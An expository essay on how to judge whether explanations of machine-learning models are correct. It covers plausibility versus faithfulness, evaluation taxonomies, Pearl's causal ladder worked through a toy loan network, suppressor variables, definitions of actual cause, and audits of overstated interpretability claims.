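# How to judge whether an explanation of a machine-learning model is correct

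## What it means to judge an explanation of a model

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. An explanation of a model is an account of why it produced a particular output, or of how it computes its outputs in general. Research on these explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability. A developer may want an explanation to find faults, a regulator to find breaches of the law, and a rejected loan applicant to learn what to change before applying again. All three need the explanation to be true of the model. But an explanation can be clear, useful and convincing without being true, and its clarity is not evidence of whether it is true.

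Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already have an explanation of any neural network in one sense, because its output follows from its input by arithmetic on the weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone with a copy of the network can repeat that arithmetic, but it teaches a reader nothing because a large network has billions of weights. Any explanation that a person can use therefore leaves out most of the computation, and it may leave out the wrong parts. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare the usual explanation methods to scientific modelling. Newtonian physics works for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and engineers who know these limits can use it safely. A lay person given a simplified model as "the explanation" of a decision rarely learns its limits.

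### The forms an explanation takes

The simplest form of explanation is the attribution, a score for each input feature that is meant to measure how much the feature mattered. For a refused loan, the scores might be 0.7 for missed payments, 0.3 for low income and 0 for age. A rationale identifies part of the input as the reason for the result. If a classifier marks the film review "good cast, but the plot is a tedious mess" as negative, the rationale might be "tedious mess". A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more". Such statements usually give the smallest change that would alter the result (*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, 2025).

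Other explanations describe what happens inside the model. A network turns input into output through layers of units, and the numbers the units compute along the way are its activations. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that, according to the explanation, carries out some behaviour. For example, a circuit might consist of a few components that detect a name already in the sentence and a few more that make the model less likely to repeat it. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers have named, such as "text about contracts". Many features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few such patterns.

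Language models also give explanations in ordinary prose when asked. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes a moral dilemma in which inaction kills four men and action kills four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose inaction, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". This reason is easy to follow, but it misled every model that was asked to use it to predict GPT-5.2's behaviour.

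An explanation's form limits what it can get right. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller, in which someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If it turned out to have three wings, they would still believe it was a bee, since it has probably lost one. Two wings would suggest a fly, and only eight legs together with no wings would suggest a spider. An attribution has to give the legs and the wings a single number each for how much the belief depends on them, and no pair of numbers captures how the belief depends on the two together.

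### Correct and convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or correctness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Papers on explanation often conflate the two, but an explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then supplies a reason for each decision of a separate classifier. Its explanations will be plausible because its training rewards plausibility, but nothing in the training makes them reflect what the classifier does. A complete list of a network's weights, by contrast, is entirely faithful but would convince nobody.

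The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but false explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, because it has legal consequences and shows no sign of being wrong. The distinction has since become common in the field. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of general-purpose models, covers how to evaluate plausibility and faithfulness under separate headings.

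Jacovi and Goldberg argue against comparing explanations by asking readers which one is better. To recognise a faithful explanation, a reader would already have to know how the model reached its output, and so would not need the explanation. Readers can only compare it with their own idea of how the task should be done. Scoring explanations against answers that people have marked as right fails for the same reason. People mark what the model should have relied on, but an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

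*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of attribution methods, uses dog breeds to illustrate the problem. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bullmastiff" and two heat maps are meant to show which pixels it used. Raters who know little about breeds may prefer the map that highlights features common to all dogs, while an expert would prefer the one that highlights features peculiar to bullmastiffs. Neither preference depends on which pixels the classifier used.

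The form of an explanation also affects how convincing readers find it. In the user study in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), on software that identifies fake reviews, participants found explanations in prose clearer and more convincing than highlighted words. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some participants also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text that it generates before it answers, or a summary of the trace. Others saw an argument about the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Participants rated the traces and summaries as less helpful than V3's arguments for understanding how R1 had arrived at its answer. This does not show that the traces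 are accurate, and Palod and colleagues doubt that they are. But readers who could tell how an answer was produced would probably not prefer an explanation from a model that had no part in producing it.

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) discusses how human ratings of explanations affect a field over time. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it sacrifices some accuracy to suit its reader. That sacrifice is often sensible. For example, a decision tree that imitates a model may be 40 levels deep, and pruning it to ten makes it readable. But people understand and trust explanations that agree with their expectations, so when those expectations are wrong, explanations that share the error get higher ratings. Researchers then publish and imitate the methods that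 scored best, without knowing whether those methods scored well because they described the model accurately or because they told people what they expected to hear.

Measuring what people achieve with an explanation, rather than what they think of it, still doesn't show whether the explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that marks words in a text as the reasons for a model's output. The system marks random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking markings and distrust the others, and they make better decisions than they would unaided, even though none of the markings are based on what the model relied on.

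Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than an all-or-nothing standard. Because an explanation is an approximation, a critic can always find some input on which it departs from the model, and they consider producing such counterexamples unproductive. A method may be reliable only for some models and tasks, or only for a certain range of inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly insist that users know the domain over which a simplified model holds. Anyone judging an explanation should therefore say where, and how closely, it matches the model.

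### Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation

Herman's criticism was partly a reply to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), whose scheme for evaluating explanations is still cited. They complained that researchers either showed a system to be useful and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models, such as short lists of rules, interpretable and optimised within it. Both habits rested on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and set out to make it measurable.

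According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, some systems need no explanation. Software that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need one because its errors do little harm. An aircraft collision-avoidance system doesn't need one either, because engineers have studied the problem and tested the solution so thoroughly that people trust it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think an explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem leaves out something that matters, so that nobody can tell from a score whether the model has got it right. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it.

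A formal problem can be incomplete for several reasons. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot write down in advance what would count as knowledge. An engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender wants a fair model, but fairness may be too abstract to encode in full. The objective can be a proxy for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can conflict in ways nobody has worked out. In all these cases, an explanation lets a person look for what the formal problem left out.

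Their taxonomy has three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. If the explanations are for doctors who diagnose a particular disease, doctors diagnose with and without them, and the experimenter counts errors found or new facts discovered. An important baseline is how much an explanation by another human helps. This is the most direct evidence and the most expensive.
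- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps human subjects and simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part. They may have to choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what change to the input would bring about a different output.
- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation dispenses with people and measures a proxy, such as how few features a model uses. It makes sense once human experiments have shown that the proxy goes with understanding, while a method is still immature, or where experiments on people would be unethical.

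Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule for choosing among the levels of evaluation is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation." They compare a mismatch to a paper on reliability that reports only accuracy. Researchers who claim to help doctors have to test doctors, or at least people on a closely related task, but measuring sparsity is enough if they just claim a sparser model.

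The rule is sound and applies more widely than the taxonomy around it. The levels grade how well an explanation serves a task and how well people understand it, but they include no separate test of whether it is true. When people choose which of two explanations is "of higher quality", their choice measures plausibility. Having people predict the model's output is a better test, because their answers are checked against the actual output, but they can predict correctly from a wrong account of the mechanism. A short false explanation scores as well on a proxy such as sparsity as a short true one. The paper does mention causality, meaning that a predicted change in output after a perturbation "will occur in the real system", but lists it with fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, usability and trust as a property that an explanation can help people to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim were defining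 interpretability, so the omission is not an error given their aim, but it leaves readers without a procedure for checking whether an explanation is correct.

### Observing, setting and asking "what if"

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about how models work be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable only if one can say what would count against it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked out what would count against claims of the form "the model produced this output because of X".

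Pearl represents a system as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and recomputing the variables that depend on it. Pearl writes this as do(*x*) to distinguish two quantities that people confuse in everyday speech. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* among cases in which *x* happens to hold, while P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* when someone makes *x* hold.

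*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association. For example, sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second level is intervention, such as what would happen if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Sales records alone cannot settle this, because earlier price rises took place in other conditions and customers may react differently now. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case had something been different, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin. A counterfactual is written P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that *y* would have occurred under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ in fact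 occurred. Answers at a higher level yield answers at the lower ones, but not the reverse. Even a perfect drug trial does not show how a patient who took the drug would have fared without it, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug over the same period.

A very small network shows all three. It decides on loans from two inputs: *m* is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and *p* is 1 if the applicant's pay is low. Each unit multiplies what it receives by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches 1 and 0 otherwise. Units A and B both receive *m* with weight 1, so both copy it. The output unit R, where 1 means refusal, receives A and *p* with weight 1 and B with weight 0. As a structural causal model:

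A = *m*;  B = *m*;  R = 1 if A + *p* ≥ 1, otherwise 0.

Let the four combinations of inputs be equally common.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Observing: refusals when the unit is 1, and when it is 0 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
| Setting: refusals after forcing the unit to 1, and to 0 | 100%, 50% | 75%, 75% |
| What if the unit had been 0, for an applicant with a missed payment and adequate pay? | approval | refusal |
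| What if the unit had been 0, for an applicant with a missed payment and low pay? | refusal | refusal |

Units A and B are equally associated with refusal, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. Forcing A's value changes the decisions, but forcing B's does not, because B is associated with refusal only through their common cause, the missed payment. Forcing A to 0 lowers the overall refusal rate to 50 per cent, but this average does not show whether A made the difference for a particular applicant. As the last two rows show, it did for one applicant, while the other would have been refused for low pay alone.

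The explanation "the network refused this applicant because unit B detected a missed payment" is false. Replacing B with A makes it true of the applicant with adequate pay. A loan officer would find both versions equally sensible, since the only difference between them is a weight of zero that the officer never sees.

A trained network of any size can be treated the same way. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines a structural causal model in a way that covers neural networks. The inputs and activations are the variables, and the weights and the rule that each unit follows supply the equations. Geiger and colleagues stress how unusual this is. People who study the weather, a brain or an economy have to infer the equations from limited data, whereas an experimenter with access to a network can read every unit and set it exactly. The experimenter can even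 compute counterfactuals, the top rung of Pearl's ladder. Pearl's method is to recover the circumstances of the actual case, make the change, and recompute. Those circumstances are largely unknown when the case is a patient, but for a network they are the recorded input. If the program also draws random numbers, as language models do when they choose words, the experimenter has to keep those fixed as well.

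We learn only about the model this way. Raising the income on an application form and running the network again shows what the network would have decided, but not whether a richer applicant would have repaid. We also learn little from finding that an intervention has some effect. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that interventions on single neurons reveal causal links to all the neurons downstream, and so merely reproduce the network's wiring. An explanation has to specify which change in a unit produces which change in the output.

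Showing what a model's activations represent is harder than testing what happens when they are changed. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the causal ladder to a language model that refuses harmful requests. One can ask whether certain activations go with refusal, whether overwriting them induces refusal, and, for one harmful prompt with which the model complied, what change to the activations would have made it refuse. They hold that counterfactual claims in this research remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A quick rerun is enough to check a claim such as "Had these activations been zero, the model would have refused." But most explanations that people want are more like "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused." Checking that claim also requires evidence that these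 activations represent recognising harm, which rerunning a single prompt cannot provide.

### Three kinds of criteria

Pearl's questions are about the model, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's are about the reader and the task. Together they give three kinds of criteria.

- **Causal criteria** require that interventions on the model have the effects that the explanation implies, and they answer the question: is it true of the model?
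- **Cognitive criteria** require that a person who has the explanation can reason about the model better than a person without it, and they answer the question: does anyone understand the model better?
- **Domain-relevant criteria** require that the explanation meet the needs of the field that uses it, such as a clinic, a court or a laboratory, and they answer the question: is it fit for its use there?

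An explanation can meet any one of these criteria and fail the others. The fictional system that marks random words improves its users' decisions but fails every causal test, while the list of weights passes the causal tests without improving decisions. This grouping orders the tests in the sections that follow and is not a standard taxonomy. It overlaps with Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy, whose human-grounded and application-grounded levels correspond roughly to the cognitive and domain-relevant criteria. Causal tests resemble their functionally-grounded level because neither needs human subjects. However, the proxies at that level stand in for how understandable an explanation is, while a causal test measures whether it is right.

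## Stating what the explanation claims and what evidence the claim needs

Suppose a bank says, "The network refused this loan application because of a missed payment." The bank could mean that the network would have approved this application without the missed payment, that missed payments generally lead this network to refuse, or that people who miss payments tend not to repay their loans. Rerunning the network once without the missed payment tests the first claim. Testing the second requires a large batch of applications, and testing the third requires records of repaid and unpaid loans. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, so nobody can judge the explanation until the bank says which one it means.

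Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) complain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that developers of explanation methods rarely state what their explanations claim. A typical method for scoring input features is an algorithm with no separate definition of a correct score. Importance then means whatever the algorithm computes, so no result could show that the scores are wrong.

### What a claim has to specify

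Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, writes that most explanation methods address why a model predicted one outcome rather than another for a given input. To answer that question, one must first specify the explanandum, the exact thing to be explained. A decision to refuse and a risk score of 0.62 are different explananda, because a feature can change the score without changing the decision.

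An explanation of why a model gave one output also needs to state which alternative output it is being compared with. Features that all dogs share may explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "bullmastiff" rather than "cat", but they cannot explain why it chose "bullmastiff" rather than "boxer", because they fit both labels. Two heat maps that highlight different parts of the photograph may therefore both be correct if they compare "bullmastiff" with different alternatives.

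A claim also needs to state which inputs it covers. Watson calls an explanation local if it answers the question for one input or a small region of inputs, and global if it does so for all inputs. A local result does not support a global claim. For example, lowering one patient's heart rate may change a model's diagnosis even if the model ignores heart rate in most other patients.

An explanation's claim may be about the model or about the world that the model's data describe. People often confuse the two because the same sentence can express both.

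### A feature that matters to the model and not to the world

A small example, which appears in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), shows how far the two can come apart. Let *z* be the quantity that a model has to predict, and let *n* be noise that has nothing to do with *z*. The model receives two features:

*x*₁ = *z* + *n*;  *x*₂ = *n*.

The best model predicts *z* exactly by subtracting *x*₂ from *x*₁, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = (*z* + *n*) − *n* = *z*. Knowing *x*₂ alone doesn't help predict *z*, but the model needs it to remove the noise from *x*₁. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable.

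Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood-pressure reading, even though age alone does not help predict who has the disease.

A model can give a suppressor a very large weight. When the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, the best linear model gives *x*₂ a weight of −*c* *s*₁/*s*₂ times the weight on *x*₁, where *c* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each feature. If *c* is 0.9 and the noise in *x*₁ is ten times as large as in *x*₂, the useless feature's weight is nine times as large as the useful one's, so ranking the features by the size of their weights would put the useless one first.

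Whether changing *x*₂ affects the output depends on how it changes. Suppose *z* is 5 and the noise *n* is 2, so that *x*₁ is 7, *x*₂ is 2 and the output is 5. If an experimenter changes *x*₂ to 3 and leaves *x*₁ alone, the output falls to 4, so the model does depend on *x*₂. If the noise had been 3, however, *x*₁ would have been 8, *x*₂ would have been 3, and the output would still have been 5. Haufe and colleagues have this second change in mind when they write, of a nearly identical example, that interventions on the suppressor would not even affect the output. Both results are correct. Editing *x*₂ alone creates a combination that would not have occurred in that case, while changing the noise changes both features together. A claim about "changing *x*₂" therefore needs to specify which change is meant.

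Haufe and colleagues report that most popular attribution methods give suppressors non-zero scores. They propose a criterion that these methods fail, the statistical association property, which requires that a feature get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. They consider this property necessary for most of what people want from explanations. Without it, a scientist who looks for causes of a disease among the highest-scoring features may study a suppressor. According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a doctor who sees a high score on a feature known to be unrelated to the disease may distrust a good model.

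They also criticise the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove a feature and measure how much the model's performance drops. Removing *x*₂ makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives it a high score passes these tests. The objection is fair if the score is meant to provide information about the disease, but the tests give the right answer if it is meant to show what the model relies on.

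### Two kinds of fidelity

Everyone agrees that explanations should be faithful, Watson writes, but they can be faithful to the model or to the system that generated the data. In his example, a model diagnoses Jack with a rare disease of which he has no symptoms. Jack may want to know what in the model led to the diagnosis, perhaps because he suspects that it used his race, or what in his body accounts for the disease. Experiments on the model are easy to run and can answer the first question, but not the second, which is as hard as any other question in medicine.

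Watson recounts a well-known case in which the two answers conflict. Researchers trained a network to predict the risk of death in patients with pneumonia, and it gave a low risk to those who also had asthma. Asthma is dangerous for such patients, but doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. Asthma did lower the network's predicted risk, but it does not protect people with pneumonia. Unlike a suppressor, asthma was associated with the outcome in the data, so a method could have the statistical association property and still mislead someone who read its scores as causes. Haufe and colleagues accept this, since they call the property necessary but not sufficient.

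Watson's distinction removes much of the disagreement, but his advice on choosing a method does not deal with suppressors. For questions about the world, he recommends conditional measures, which test whether a feature adds information about the target once the other features are known. A suppressor does add such information. Someone who knows only that *x*₁ is 7 cannot tell how much of it is noise, but if they learn that *x*₂ is 2, they can work out that *z* is 5. Watson also asks for a structural causal model of the system, which would identify the suppressor by showing that *x*₂ is connected with *z* only through *x*₁.

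Even a claim about the model alone may need to be more precise than "the explanation is faithful to the model". Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or it may be using sex to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. Suppose men score a few points higher than women on an entrance test for reasons unrelated to the job, and the model subtracts those points. Two applicants with the same test score but different sexes then get different ratings, but the ratings no longer favour either group on average. A regulator who requires applicants who differ only in sex to get the same rating would object to this model, while one who compares average outcomes would not. Neither regulator could determine from an attribution score for sex whether the model breaks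 the rule.

### What makes something a cause

Most explanations use the word "because", and there are several accounts of what makes such a statement true. Watson adopts one from the philosopher James Woodward, who sets three conditions for a causal explanation. Applied to the suggestion that the model diagnosed Jack because of his heart rate, they are:

- The account is at least approximately accurate, and Jack's heart rate and diagnosis are what it says they are.
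- According to the account, setting the heart rate to Jack's actual value produces the diagnosis.
- Some other heart rate would change the diagnosis, and the account correctly gives the diagnosis that would result.

To check the third condition, one can copy Jack's record, lower the heart rate and run the model again. If the model no longer diagnoses the disease, Watson concludes that heart rate was causally responsible for the prediction. He treats the second condition as requiring sufficiency and the third as requiring necessity.

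In the small loan network from the previous section, units A and B both register a missed payment, but B has a weight of zero, so only A or low pay (*p*) can lead to refusal. For an applicant with a missed payment and adequate pay, unit A meets all three conditions, but unit B fails the third because changing its value never changes the decision.

The applicant with both a missed payment and low pay is a harder case. Changing A alone or *p* alone doesn't reverse the refusal, so neither meets the third condition by itself, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed to the refusal. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough alone.

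Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, use structural equations to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Their standard example is a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Their definition has changed over the years, and the answer depends on the version:

- **The earlier definition** makes the lightning and the match each a cause. It asks whether the fire depends on the lightning under some permitted contingency, even one that did not occur. As *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains, the fire does depend on the lightning if we suppose that the arsonist dropped no match, and it depends on the match if we suppose that there was no lightning.
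- **The modified definition**, which Halpern introduced in 2015, makes neither of them a cause alone. It lets us hold other variables fixed only at the values that they actually had. The match did fall, so the forest would have burned without the lightning. The cause is the lightning and the match together, as *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) sets out.

The definition also requires a cause to contain nothing superfluous. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that without this requirement, "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire.

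For the applicant with both a missed payment and low pay, the earlier definition counts each problem as a cause of the refusal, and the modified definition counts the pair as the cause. Neither definition counts unit B, since the decision doesn't depend on B under any contingency. This is an advantage over switching off one unit at a time, because switching off either A or B alone doesn't change the decision for this applicant. Someone who relied only on that test would wrongly treat a real but duplicated reason like an idle unit.

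The network would respond to every intervention in the same way under both versions, which differ only in what counts as a cause. Someone judging the explanation therefore cannot reject "the missed payment caused the refusal" without asking which meaning of "caused" the author intended. The difference matters in practice because an applicant who hears only about the missed payment, and assumes they would have been accepted without it, may clear the debt, apply again and be refused again.

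Halpern and Pearl also hold that any causal claim is relative to a particular structural model. If the structural model treats A and B as a single variable, "the network's record of the missed payment", that variable is a cause of the refusal of the applicant with adequate pay, but if it separates the two units, only A is a cause. Anyone who says that part of a network caused an output should therefore say how they divided the network.

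The second part of *Causes and Explanations* defines an explanation relative to what its hearer knows. Roughly, it is a fact that the hearer is not already certain of and that, if true, would be a cause of the event in every situation the hearer considers possible. An explanation can therefore be true and still fail for a particular person. A missed payment may explain a loan refusal to a colleague who has not seen the file, but not to the loan officer who already knows about the payment. Tests on the network can check the causal part of this definition, but not the part about the hearer.

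### Matching the claim to the evidence

Once the claim is clear, the next step is to work out what evidence would support it. Joshi and colleagues explain what a positive result at each of Pearl's levels would and would not establish about the language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: do certain activations go with refusal? | An observer can predict refusal from this layer of the network | The model represents or computes refusal in this layer |
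| Intervention: does overwriting the activations induce refusal? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) |
| Counterfactual: on one harmful prompt with which the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal on this prompt | The change would do the same on other prompts |

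Much of the evidence at the level of association comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Suppose a probe trained on one layer identifies whether a text is positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence that the information is available in that layer, but not that the model uses it. In the extreme case of unit B, a probe could detect the missed payment with 100 per cent accuracy, although B has no influence on any decision.

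Interventions can show that a component influences an outcome, but people often overstate the kind of influence it has. A component is sufficient for an outcome if activating it produces the outcome, and necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In the loan network, forcing A to 1 produces a refusal whatever the applicant's pay, so A is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because low pay also produces a refusal. If the bank's engineers raised the threshold for refusal from 1 to 2, the network would refuse only applicants with both problems. A would then be necessary but no longer sufficient.

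Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often blur this distinction when they use activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from another run. If patching a set of components changes the behaviour, researchers may call the set "the mechanism" for it. This implies that the components are necessary and that no other set would do, but the experiment has shown only that patching them is one way to change the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call this sufficiency, but the result they describe is weaker than the word suggests, because it is a shift in the average output over many prompts. A patch that raised the refusal rate from 10 to 30 per cent would qualify, even though the model would still not refuse most prompts.

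One proposal is to patch in both directions. The first test puts activations from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, to see whether the behaviour appears. The second does the reverse, to see whether it disappears. Using both is a clear improvement on using one, but the second test can miss a component's role when the behaviour is overdetermined. If another component would have produced the same output, replacing the activations of the one under test changes nothing. Success in both directions also doesn't show that the components are the only ones that would pass.

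Being able to control a behaviour also does not show how the model represents the concept involved. Researchers can often make a model more polite or more likely to refuse by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. If adding more of the vector has a larger effect, they have found a way to control the behaviour. They need more evidence to claim that the model "has a refusal variable" and that the vector is that variable. Joshi and colleagues point out that the vector may combine several concepts, that other vectors may work equally well, and that the effect may come from a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation does not use. They would want to see that the vector works on other kinds of text, affects little else, and interacts with the rest of the computation as a variable for that concept should.

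### Can a rerun settle a counterfactual claim?

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems to conflict with Watson's view that if a model is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, "counterfactuals can be directly observed with the push of a button."

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The counterfactual question is what the model would have answered if its fifth-layer activations had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, activation patching makes this change but lacks the structural model that the other steps of Pearl's method need. They ask what in the model's internal state, besides the recorded activations, determined its answer of "Paris".

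In a deterministic network, nothing more is needed, because the recorded input supplies all the circumstances and the network's own equations are the structural model. Joshi and colleagues in effect concede this in the refusal example, where they accept that a result for a single prompt supports the claim "this change would have produced a refusal here". Their argument therefore fails as an objection to claims about activations.

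It succeeds against claims about concepts, as the loan network again shows. One such claim, about the applicant with a missed payment and adequate pay, is "Had the network not registered the missed payment, it would have approved the loan." The network approves the loan if we set A to 0 and refuses it if we set B to 0. Each rerun is exact, but we have to decide which one corresponds to "not registering the missed payment", and we can't tell the two units apart by observation.

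We can avoid this problem in this network because the missed payment is an input, so we can change it to 0 and let the network recompute everything that depends on it. There is no such input for "the model recognised the request as harmful", and several sets of activations may fit that description equally well. If editing one set leads to refusal and editing another does not, further reruns will not show which edit counts as recognising harm. Researchers also have to decide what else should change when that recognition changes. A model that judges a request harmful might also judge the user hostile, and an edit that changes only the first judgement may create a state that the model never enters by itself. The same problem arose with *x*₂, where editing one entry and changing the noise gave different results.

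The "controlled supervision" that Joshi and colleagues ask for would consist of examples in which one concept varies while others stay the same. Their example uses sentiment and topic. If every positive text in a collection is about films and every negative one is about politics, researchers cannot tell from the collection whether some activations represent sentiment or topic. If they add negative film reviews and positive political articles, they can begin to separate the two. This narrows the possible interpretations but may not leave only one, a problem statisticians call identifiability.

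### How often claims go beyond their evidence

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how common these mismatches are. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, published between 2021 and 2026. They graded each claim twice on Pearl's three levels, once for the evidence that the method could provide and once for the strength of the wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. They recorded a gap when the wording had a higher grade than the method. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of annotations using a codebook. People supervised it and checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, finding that 84 per cent needed no correction.

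Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5 per cent had a gap, meaning that the wording was stronger than the evidence supported (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 44 to 63 per cent). The wording was one level too high in 41.1 per cent of the claims, typically because a paper used patching and then wrote of "the circuit". It was two levels too high in another 12.4 per cent, as when a paper used a probe and concluded that a model "encodes" something. Gaps were equally common in the abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the result.

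To check the grades, Joshi and colleagues had seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, classify the same claims. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Agreement was 0.66 on the methods but 0.56 on the wording, and all seven models graded the wording the same way for 34.4 per cent of the claims. The lowest share of claims with a gap was 34.4 per cent, from DeepSeek V3, and the highest was 65.6 per cent, from Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9 per cent with a fixed prompt, nearly 12 percentage points lower than in the main annotation.

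Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that language models trained on the same research papers may share the same biases, so their agreement doesn't prove them right. The grades also depend on conventions for interpreting wording. A hedged claim such as "may encode" counts as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim of uniqueness even if the writers only mean the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues removed the gaps that rested entirely on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0 per cent. They warn against citing the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

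The standard itself is also inconsistent. The codebook treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The codebook also classifies interchange interventions, in which researchers swap activations between two inputs, as interventional evidence, while the checklist classifies them as counterfactual. A claim that a model "encodes" something, based only on a probe, would therefore be two levels too strong under the codebook but acceptable under the checklist. The study supports the conclusion that researchers have no settled meaning for these verbs, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many claims are overstated. Anyone judging a paper should check what experiment was done rather than rely on the verb.

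*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) reports a smaller audit, which examined the assumptions that connect a result to a causal conclusion. For instance, if patching some components changes a behaviour, concluding that these components normally produce it assumes that the patch did not activate some other pathway that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu chose ten papers, both early and recent, to cover several kinds of research on the inside of models. They do not claim that the ten are representative. A single coder recorded whether each paper's abstract made a causal claim, whether the main text stated the assumptions behind it, and whether the researchers tested any of them. The coder also recorded whether the paper treated a good score on some measure as causal support without separately stating the assumptions needed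 to justify doing so.

None of the ten papers had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None tested an assumption directly, but three examined how sensitive their results were. Five papers treated a score as causal support in the way described, three did so in part, and two distinguished a score from causal support. Those two were both about the failings of existing methods.

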